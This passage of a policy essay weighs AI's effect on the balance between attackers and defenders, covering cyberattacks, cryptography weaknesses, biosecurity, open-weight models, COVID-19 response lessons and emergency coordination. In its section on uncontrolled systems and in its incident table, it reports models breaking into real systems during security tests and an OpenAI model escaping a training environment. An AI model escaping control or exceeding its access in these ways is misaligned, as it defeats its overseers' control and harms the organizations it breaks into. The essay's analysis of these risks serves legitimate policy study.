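For much of 2026, defenders seemed to have used their time well. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and by late September attacks had not risen comparably (Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In October, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

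On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its findings give some support to both sides of the argument. The attackers had combined tools meant for practice attacks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kind of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be quieter. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

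From April to June, Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month of unauthorized access to personal data, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, an increase from about 10 a day to about 52. The count excludes financial and telecommunications companies.

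It is not known how much of the increase AI caused. Nippon.com reports that AI is believed to have helped with many of the breaches, but the regulator's figures do not measure this. One intrusion at a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers. Still, the timing fits the NCSC's account, and AI probably contributed to the increase.

The optimistic view is that this is a transition. People had similar fears in the 2000s, when easy hacking tools became widely available, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank. Attackers used the tools, but so did serious defenders, and testing with them became routine. Defenders also have the advantage of owning the systems, so they can read the code, try out an attack at leisure and fix the weaknesses it exposes. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC on using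 AI to harden systems and detect threats.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC official whose argument Martin reports, explains why defenders may nevertheless lag for a while. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack succeeds, and the attacker loses almost nothing when one fails. A defender's AI works on live systems, where it is often unclear whether an action helped. A bad patch can shut down a business just as an attack can, so a person has to approve patches. Chismon wants organizations to start with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing threat reports, while they improve their security in the traditional way.

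Money is another constraint. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. A large bank can rewrite old software and employ people to check an AI's work, but a small hospital may not know what software it is running. Well-run organizations will probably become safer than they were before AI, while the rest fare much worse for a few years.

All of them have less and less time to respond. Two models recently solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. An organization that needs 30 days to fix half of its machines is far from meeting that standard.

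Governments can help slower organizations defend themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Each organization would control its own agents, while national services scanned for exposed machines and blocked known malicious sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the agency expects "significant delivery challenges". The design is more polycentric than its name suggests, but it relies on central scanning and blocking that a small hospital could not provide for itself.

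So far, the damage from cyberattacks has been costly but recoverable. Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks this is partly because people can usually use advanced code for offsetting good as well as for harm. He told Computer Weekly that AI puts this in doubt, and that he worries most about the number of new actors who can get powerful tools.

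### The encryption weaknesses

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics. Cryptographers designed those standards to withstand quantum computers, and organizations had expected to take years to adopt them. Both companies will now finish adopting them in the first half of 2027.

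This is close to the best case for defenders, because companies with a reason to protect the internet found the problem first and a replacement already existed. If the same ability had first appeared in an open-weight model, attackers would have had access to it at the same time as defenders.

It is less clear how long the advantage will last. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third could too, and others now know from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies acknowledge that there are also laboratories outside the United States. Everyone who uses the affected cryptography also has to replace it, including organizations that patch slowly. If the weaknesses affect the secrecy of messages, an attacker could later read messages it has already recorded, and no upgrade would prevent that.

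Common-cause failure is as much of a danger here as it is among regulators who rely on the same evidence. Thousands of organizations run their own security, but many depend on the same mathematics, so a single flaw could expose them all. Moving them to one new set of standards fixes the present weakness but creates another shared dependence. Anthropic reported that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on standards designed to resist quantum computers, though *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged it impractical.

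Warning people was difficult. Defenders who get a head start have to tell many others what to do without telling attackers where to look. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be accelerated immediately, and eight technology companies supported the call. The same day, the agency joined a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and that the price of bitcoin plunged.

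### Biology

Protecting people from a pathogen is harder than patching software. A vaccine takes time to design, test and manufacture, and people then have to agree to take it, while a contagious pathogen spreads on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

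Studies have reached different conclusions about how much AI helps would-be attackers, partly because some test how well models answer questions and others test whether people with AI do better at laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in their own areas of expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

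The trial is good evidence that practical skill was still a barrier in the summer of 2025. It provides little evidence about what a novice could do with today's models, which are much better, or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from expert advice.

Screening DNA orders can exploit that barrier, because most people cannot easily make the DNA themselves. But the screening software, like other software, has to be patched as new ways around it appear. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could disguise harmful proteins from the software that DNA companies use to check orders. They told the companies and worked with them on a fix before publishing. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A fairly decentralized group of researchers and companies had strengthened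 the defense, though a determined attacker could still try the 3% that the software missed, or order from a company that had not installed the fix.

Filtration and monitoring do not depend on guessing what an attacker will make. Filters remove unfamiliar viruses as well as familiar ones, and some monitoring can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. But most buildings lack good filtration, and replacing ventilation systems takes years. If open models released in the next year or two can help someone cause a pandemic, they will be available long before most buildings have good filtration.

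### Persuasion and fakes

AI also makes it cheaper to produce convincing fakes and propaganda. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 language models were with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training made a model up to about 50% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. The researchers paid people to talk with the models. Getting strangers to do so outside an experiment is harder, which probably limits the effect there.

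One of Buterin's favorite defenses is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful, so no central office has to decide what is true. But reaching that agreement takes time, and researchers have found that notes often appear too late to prevent most of a post's spread.

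Decentralized defense is still more attractive here than in biology. A central authority with the power to remove falsehoods could also remove criticism of itself. Most false beliefs do limited damage before somebody corrects them, so platforms can risk experimenting. The exception is a fake that causes a sudden, irreversible act, such as a forged order during a military crisis. Armed forces can guard against this by confirming orders through a second channel, which doesn't require improving public debate.

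### Should developers publish the weights?

Open-weight models give defenders several advantages. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. A security team in a poor country can search its software for flaws cheaply, and no foreign government or company can switch the model off. Outside researchers can examine how the model works. Supporters also argue that a model should be judged against what people could already do with search engines and existing models, since restricting one that adds nothing new would do harm without any benefit.

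Security experts have long made a similar argument about publishing code. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes legal scholar Peter Swire's view that openness helps software's defenders more than hackers. Flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of one can repair it. Armies, by contrast, do not publish maps of their minefields, because they would learn little from outsiders by doing so.

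A published model resembles open-source code in some ways, but the most important difference is that its developer can't fix a problem in copies already released. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers can issue a fix. If a model turns out to help people make a pathogen, DNA companies and hospitals have to provide the protection instead. The argument for openness is therefore strong where other people can respond quickly to what a model reveals, as they often can with software, and weak where they cannot.

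A general-purpose model's useful capabilities are hard to release without its dangerous ones. The same weights that help a programmer find a software flaw may also contain advanced knowledge of biology. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often train it to stop refusing at little cost.

A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from models' training data. The resulting models knew much less about the subject but performed about as well on other tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training aimed at restoring the missing knowledge, far more than earlier safeguards could. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A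 more capable model might also work out the missing information for itself.

Filtering would let developers share models that are good at fixing software while withholding some biological knowledge, without needing a world agency. It would not help with hacking in the same way, because finding flaws takes nearly the same skill whether the goal is to repair or exploit them. The best available compromise for hacking is to give defenders a capability before it appears in models with public weights. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the delay mainly helps organizations that can patch in weeks.

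### A system that nobody controls

Most defensive technology is designed to stop people or groups with limited means. An AI system that has escaped its developer's control, by contrast, might work around the clock, copy itself and adapt to each defense. It might also already be part of the defenses, if organizations use the same model to protect their networks.

Good security does help in the early stages. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of these tests. Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Better protection of those passwords would have stopped some of them. Secure computers, careful payment checks and DNA screening reduce what an uncontrolled system could acquire, whatever its motives.

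None of this would be reliable against a system much more capable than its opponents, particularly one that could persuade people to help it. Buterin thought the most convincing criticism of his first essay was that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone had built the defenses, so in his 2025 essay he considered what regulation he would support in that case.

Buterin would start with liability. He suggests, among other things, making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone with a data center or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it. The usual weakness of liability is that few of them could pay for a catastrophe. Buterin adds that liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

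If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that let them run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed a permission each week. The permission would cover every such chip or none, so the bodies could not single out a country or company. Consumer devices would be exempt.

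Buterin distrusts central control, so this proposal is a large concession. He still relies on decentralized defenses in ordinary times, but he wants a worldwide off switch for the worst case. The switch would also be hard to build in time, because the chips developers already own lack the necessary component and any country that made its own chips could leave it out.

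## What does COVID-19 show about centralized and decentralized responses?

Buterin's plan for an off switch assumes that central control is most useful in an emergency. COVID-19 is the largest recent test of that assumption. Nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months but organized its response very differently from others.

The response to COVID-19 could be centralized in three separate ways. Within a country, the national government could direct the response or leave it to states and cities. Governments could adopt a common policy or each choose their own. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, could have more or less power over its members. Evidence about one kind of centralization may not apply to the others. New Zealand, for example, ran a highly centralized response at home but ignored the WHO's advice on travel.

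### Federal and unitary states

A federal country divides power between the national government and states or provinces, while a unitary country keeps most of it at the center. The best way to compare their results is by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, because reported COVID-19 deaths depend too much on testing. India reported 18.3 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people over 2020 and 2021, but *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts its excess deaths at 152.5 per 100,000, more than eight times as many.

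Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, compared reported cases and deaths in 80 countries during 2020 and concluded that federal countries did worse. They report an average of 69.2 deaths per thousand people in countries with powerful regions and 4.5 in those with weak regions. But they also report 351 deaths per thousand for the United States, which would mean that more than a third of Americans died. That number matches the country's death toll in thousands, so they appear to have used totals, not rates. Federal countries tend to be large, and a large country has more deaths even if each person's risk is the same. The statistical models account for age and population density but not for population, so the result may mostly reflect size.

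Comparisons that adjust for population find a much weaker link between decentralization and deaths. Across up to 113 countries, federal ones reported somewhat more deaths per person, but a finer measure of regional power no longer predicted deaths by mid-2021. Across 445 regions in 26 mostly rich countries, regions with more power had fewer excess deaths over 2020 and 2021, but not after adjusting for whether they had enough money for their responsibilities. Regions with large responsibilities and small budgets did worse. Regions in countries with effective national governments had fewer deaths, regardless of how much power the regions had. González (2025) notes in *Federalism, intergovernmental conflict, and the COVID-19 crises in Latin America* that earlier studies had found no clear relationship between federalism and deaths.

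*Lessons learned and lessons missed* estimates excess deaths in 40 industrialized countries over 52 weeks before mass vaccination. Sorting some of those countries by type of government shows why the relationship is so weak:

| Deaths compared with the expected number | Federal | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6% lower | Australia | Iceland, New Zealand |
| No detectable change | | Norway, South Korea |
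| 15–20% higher | Belgium, Switzerland | Bulgaria, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania |
| At least 20% higher | United States | Czechia, Poland, Slovakia |

### Three pairs of countries

Federal Germany and more centralized France had similar rates of excess death over 2020 and 2021, and which did better depends on the method of estimation. Federalism seemed to help Germany in the first wave. By the end of June 2020 Germany had reported about 9,000 deaths, while France, with a smaller population, had reported about 30,000. Germany had many public and private laboratories that could start testing early, and its local health offices traced contacts. The following winter, the chancellor and the leaders of the 16 states argued repeatedly over restrictions, and Germany reported more than 60,000 further deaths between October and March. In April 2021 parliament passed an "emergency brake" that imposed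 national rules on any district with too many infections.

Federal systems can also work very differently from one another. Kuhn and Morlino (2021), in *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, examined laws, political decisions and news reports from March to August 2020. They found less legal and political conflict in Germany than in Italy, although Germany is more decentralized, and they attribute this to Germany's institutions and political culture.

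Australia and the United States are both federal, but Australia handled COVID-19 far better. The prime minister and state leaders formed a "national cabinet" in March 2020 and met frequently. The states still disagreed, and several closed their borders to other states. These closures helped when infections escaped from quarantine hotels in Victoria. About 800 of the roughly 900 Australians who died of COVID-19 that year were in Victoria, and the other states mostly avoided its outbreak. American states also made their own rules, but people could drive freely between them, so infections kept spreading into cautious states from their neighbors.

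South Korea and China are both unitary states, and both controlled the virus early. South Korea relied mainly on testing and contact tracing, and never ordered a national lockdown. China locked down Wuhan in January 2020 and then suppressed outbreaks for almost three years. China's response would be the pandemic's best argument for central control if it were judged only on that period.

But in December 2022 the government abruptly abandoned the policy, when many of its oldest citizens had not had enough vaccine doses. It had never approved the most effective foreign vaccines for general use. No province had been able to try a gradual exit first so that others could learn from it. Most outside estimates put the deaths that followed at one to two million. Still, two million deaths would be about 140 per 100,000 people, less than half the American rate over the whole pandemic. Central control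 saved a great many lives in China, but the same concentration of power made a serious mistake harder to correct.

### What else differed

Type of government was only one of many differences between these countries:

- Age: COVID-19 mostly killed older people, so countries with young populations had an advantage.
- Geography: Australia, New Zealand and Iceland are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed.
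- Trust: people who trust their government and one another are more likely to follow rules that nobody can fully enforce.
- State capacity: a government needs competent officials, laboratories and hospitals, whatever its constitution. South Korea had changed its law to allow faster approval of tests after an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015.

Results also varied greatly within countries, among states under the same national constitution. Life expectancy in 2020 fell by 0.77 years in Saxony but did not fall in Saarland, according to *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality*. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that three northern states had fewer deaths than expected in the first year. In India, eight states had excess death rates above 200 per 100,000, while several others were below the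 world average of about 120.

Most European countries also changed their arrangements during the pandemic, centralizing decisions in the first wave and loosening control later. If the worst-hit countries centralized most, central control would be associated with more deaths even if it helped. Specific episodes are more informative than comparisons between countries because they can show how a particular arrangement caused a success or failure.

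### One test for a whole country

In January 2020, the job of making America's first coronavirus test went to a small laboratory at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The laboratory had two or three scientists, an annual budget of at most $300,000 and no procedures for manufacturing tests, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the U.S. health department's Office of Inspector General. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

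The laboratory had no samples of the virus, so it needed synthetic viral material to check that its test worked. Outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks. Another CDC laboratory, which was already making the test's ingredients, agreed to make the viral material too. That laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart because a trace of viral material in the ingredients could make a clean sample test positive.

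The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the test on 4 February. Two days later, a final quality check suggested that the kit could fail 33% of the time, but the CDC sent it out anyway, according to NPR's *CDC Report* (2020). Ten public health laboratories had reported problems by 10 February, and 26 had by 12 February. The FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were still testing until it learned on 21 February that only seven were, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022).

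An FDA official who inspected the CDC concluded that the test's design was sound and that contamination had caused the problem. A later CDC study attributed it to contamination of one component and a design flaw in another, according to BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*.

Errors in a new test are not surprising, but the error in the CDC's test mattered so much because no other American test had authorization until 29 February. Testing looked decentralized because the CDC had supplied 115 laboratories, but they all depended on one kit, which makes this a clear example of common-cause failure. The law made the problem worse. Hospital laboratories could normally use tests they had developed themselves, but once an emergency was declared they needed the FDA's permission, and many did not know they could apply. South Korea, by contrast, authorized a private company's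 test on 4 February, the same day the CDC's test was authorized, and tests from three more companies by the end of the month.

On 29 February the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use their own tests before it had reviewed them, and 245 laboratories had told the agency by 11 May that they would. The FDA also let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorization, and some of the 164 on the market by the end of April were poor. Several suppliers would have protected the country from the CDC's mistake, but somebody still had to check their tests.

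Nobody knows how many people died because of the delay. Italy and Britain also lost control of the virus, even though they had working tests in February.

### Several vaccines, one buyer

The American government avoided this mistake with vaccines. Its program, Operation Warp Speed, backed six candidates that used three technologies. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing them, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors. In some cases the government paid companies to begin large-scale manufacturing during clinical trials, knowing it might have to throw the doses away.

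Two of the six received emergency authorization that December, after trials showed about 95% efficacy. Production was slower than planned. The program had aimed for 300 million doses, with the first due by January, but GAO reports that companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month.

The other vaccine candidates show why backing several was wise. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after it produced a weak immune response in older people, and the United States never authorized AstraZeneca's. Australia relied heavily on AstraZeneca's vaccine and one from the University of Queensland. It abandoned the Queensland vaccine in December 2020 because recipients could falsely test positive for HIV, and in April 2021 it advised against giving AstraZeneca's to people under 50 because of rare blood clots. By the end of June, fewer than one in ten Australians were fully vaccinated.

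Competing teams took a variety of scientific approaches to COVID-19 vaccines, which supports the case for decentralization. But few companies would have built factories for vaccines that might fail unless somebody else bore much of the loss. A few national governments acted as large central funders and took on that risk, and some had also paid for the earlier research the vaccines depended on.

Developing a vaccine is a best-shot problem, meaning that the result depends on the most successful attempt, so the failed COVID-19 candidates did not cancel out the successful ones. Governments could copy this model for AI by funding several approaches to safety research or to defenses against pathogens. But letting each developer choose its own level of caution would be a mistake, because a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

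### Countries that went their own way

In January 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders anyway, and had fewer deaths than in a normal year. In March the WHO told the public that the virus was not airborne, when Japan was already advising people to avoid crowded and poorly ventilated rooms. A world body with the power to impose its advice could have made every country repeat both errors.

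Having several regulators helped to detect a rare side effect of AstraZeneca's vaccine. In March 2021 Denmark suspended the vaccine after reports of blood clots, and doctors in Norway and Germany soon worked out how it could cause them. The European Union's medicines regulator, which had data from many countries, then confirmed a possible link. But the suspensions also made some people less willing to accept a vaccine that would probably have protected them.

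Running many experiments did not guarantee that anyone learned from them. In the first months, hospitals around the world ran hundreds of small drug trials, most of which had too few patients to show whether the drugs worked. Britain enrolled thousands of patients from its national health service in a single trial called RECOVERY. In June 2020 the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and doctors everywhere could use the result.

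The clearest failures of decentralization involved scarce supplies. Shafi and Mallinson note that the federal government left much of the work of obtaining protective equipment to the states. The states bid against one another and against it, which raised prices without producing more masks. New York's governor compared this to bidding on eBay against the other 49 states. Each state acted sensibly on its own, but a single buyer could have sent the masks to the hospitals that needed them most.

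In early March 2020 Germany banned exports of protective equipment and France requisitioned its stock of masks, while Italy was asking for help. The EU then introduced controls on exports to the rest of the world and persuaded its members to lift their restrictions on exports to one another. In March 2021 Italy used a similar EU rule for vaccines to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia.

Poor countries fared worst. A joint program called COVAX planned to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but rich countries had already bought most of the early supply. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, then restricted exports during its own surge in cases. By the deadline, COVAX had delivered fewer than half of the planned doses, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

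EU members bought vaccines together, so small countries got them on the same terms as large ones. The EU started more slowly than Britain and the United States, but by the summer of 2021 it had roughly caught up with the Americans.

### The WHO and the pandemic agreement

The WHO could not make China share information promptly. International rules require a government to report a potential global emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the WHO cannot enter a country without permission or punish one for reporting late. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January 2020, but officials had told them not to publish without approval. On 11 January a Shanghai scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, released the sequence through an Australian colleague. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". By acting alone, he gave the world a head start on tests and vaccines,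 which is a useful counterexample to the unilateralist's curse.

Late information was only part of the problem. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, yet many governments did little until March. Stronger powers to investigate might have let the WHO warn governments days or weeks earlier, but would not have made them act.

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, which the WHO describes as the first of its kind and legally binding. Under its terms, the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Its main innovation is a bargain in which countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. The United States has since left the WHO, so the agreement would not bind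 the country where several of the largest manufacturers are based.

The agreement is not yet in force. Governments left the details of the bargain to an annex and have been unable to agree on it since July 2025, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Developing countries fear that they will hand over samples and wait for charity, as they did in 2021. The African group proposes a "federated model" in which samples and data stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with them and a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. This design is quite polycentric because local authorities would control the samples and a central body would handle the vaccines.

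More than six years after the COVID-19 outbreak, governments still have not agreed on how to share vaccines in the next one. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September talks ended without consensus and that some delegations thought there was no reason to rush. After two more weeks of talks in November, members said they would finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even then, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

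### Would an AI disaster be similar?

If someone used AI to make a pathogen, the evidence from COVID-19 would apply quite directly, because the same laboratories, health ministries and vaccine companies would have to respond. It would help to have several test suppliers, different types of vaccine and an agreed way to share supplies. But an attacker could release a pathogen in many cities at once, so countries might not get the weeks of warning that others had in 2020 from seeing Italy's hospitals overwhelmed.

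COVID-19 is a weaker comparison for an AI system that escapes control or for a race between developers. Doctors could see sick patients and count cases, even if they did so late, but a dangerous ability in an AI model may be invisible until someone tests for it, and the test may miss it. Emergency powers over AI would be of little use against a danger nobody had detected.

Governments disagreed about how to respond to COVID-19, but almost all of them wanted to limit its spread, and nobody profited from making the virus more infectious. AI developers do profit from making models more capable, and their governments often want them to succeed, so a proposal to slow AI development faces opponents that a campaign against a virus does not.

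Many decentralized successes during the pandemic depended on time and distance. Western Australia could turn away travelers from Victoria, and countries that were hit later could copy treatments that had worked elsewhere. A state cannot keep out a downloaded AI model as easily as it can turn away travelers. If a faulty AI system were already running in hospitals and power companies on every continent, it might fail in all of them on the same day, and no country could learn from another's earlier experience.

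## Can many institutions act fast enough in an AI emergency?

To respond to an emergency, somebody has to detect the problem, warn the people who can act, decide what to do, and do it. The total delay is the sum of the times these four steps take, so a very fast last step achieves little if the first is slow. The table gives rough times for five emergencies, counted from the moment each began.

| Emergency | Detection | Warning | Decision and first action |
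|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | Plant staff knew at once; Sweden detected the fallout after just over two days | The Soviet government announced it after nearly three days | Evacuation of the nearest city began after 36 hours |
| Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the internet, November 1988 | A few hours | About six hours | Programmers posted a first fix after about nine hours |
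| Collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Immediate | Immediate, since the bankruptcy was public | Central banks agreed on new emergency lending in three days |
| Faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, July 2024 | Minutes, as customers' computers crashed | Hours | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days |
| OpenAI model's escape from an offline training environment, September 2026 | The same day | The public heard about five days later | OpenAI stopped the training run the same day |

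The Soviet government knew about Chernobyl long before it told anyone abroad. Other countries found out because a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant. When the Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988, a friend of its author sent out instructions for stopping it, but the worm had disrupted the network so badly that the message arrived more than a day late.

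Having many institutions helps with detection and can hurt decisions. Suppose each of *n* institutions takes an average of *T* days to notice a problem, with the same chance of noticing it each day and no influence on the others. Suppose each also takes an average of *T* days to agree to a response. Then

average wait for the first to notice = *T* / *n*

average wait for the last to agree = *T* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

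If ten institutions take an average of ten days each to recognize an emergency, the first notices after one day on average, but the last agrees after 29. To allow a fast response, anyone should be able to raise the alarm, and very few should have to agree before somebody acts. The one-day figure is too optimistic if the institutions all rely on the same tests.

### Negotiations and doublings

The pace of AI is a separate difficulty. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If that continued for *m* months,

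time horizon = 27 hours × 2^(*m*/3.6)

Governments took nearly three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, from 1995 to 1997, and it did not enter into force until 2005. Over a three-year negotiation, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold to roughly 14 years of full-time work.

The 14-year figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase in task length was much easier for models from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

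The most serious objection is that METR's trend may not hold for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A fixed 33-fold error would shift the timeline by only about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the trend. If they doubled once a year, they would still grow eightfold during a three-year negotiation. A treaty that named particular dangerous models or test scores would probably be out of date before it took effect, so it would need a quick way to revise them.

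### Response teams

Computer security teams respond to incidents across borders without a treaty. After the Morris worm, the American military's research agency paid for the CERT Coordination Center, which helped victims and passed on warnings. Komaitis points out that it never became a global authority. Instead, countries, companies and universities set up their own teams. After a second worm in 1989 showed how badly these teams communicated, they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990 to exchange information.

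FIRST now has hundreds of member teams. Existing members sponsor new ones, so a team that asks another for help is usually asking someone a fellow member has vouched for. Members label each message to show how widely it may be shared, so a bank can tell a competitor about an attack without telling the public. Each team can act on its own networks without anyone's permission.

Decentralized coordination can work when many countries have to act at once. In March 2009, researchers learned that the Conficker worm would soon start looking for instructions at 50,000 new web addresses a day, spread over more than a hundred top-level domains. Security companies, ICANN and the national registries had less than a month to block the addresses, and they largely succeeded. But they could not remove the worm from the computers it had already infected, and millions stayed infected.

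Trust of this kind can break down when governments are in conflict. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI forum could similarly lose its Chinese or American members during a crisis between the two countries, when it would need both.

### Swap lines

Central banks moved much more money, almost as quickly. Many European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy long-term American assets. When Lehman failed on 15 September 2008, lenders stopped renewing the loans. Europe's central banks could not create dollars to replace them, so the Federal Reserve supplied dollars through swap lines. In a swap line, the Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars for an equal value of that bank's currency, and the two agree to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The other central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial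 banks and takes the loss if they don't repay.

The Fed had opened swap lines with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank in December 2007. On 18 September 2008 it enlarged them and added lines with the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada. By the end of October, 14 central banks had lines, and in December they owed the Fed about $580 billion.

Preparation explains a lot of this speed. The Fed had used swap lines since 1962, and had set up emergency ones within days of the September 11 attacks. The heads of the main central banks met in Basel every two months. Only two institutions had to agree to each line, neither needed a legislature's approval, and the Fed could not run out of dollars.

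The central banks were not equals, since the Fed chose whom to help and turned Iceland down. They also shared a goal, unlike AI developers in a race. Still, governments could copy some of the preparation. The national evaluation institutes already have standing contacts, but they lack an equivalent of the Fed's reserves. For AI, that would mean investigators with a legal right to examine a model at short notice and enough computing power to do it.

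### Reporting deadlines

Three jurisdictions have set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious AI incidents:

- California gives large developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

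One incident can fall under several sets of rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has a single document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but different companies within the group are responsible for each.

These deadlines are useful for investigating an accident and preventing the next one, but most are too long for an emergency, when somebody has to act within hours. They also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't apply to incidents the developer misses. A strict deadline could even discourage a careless company from looking for incidents.

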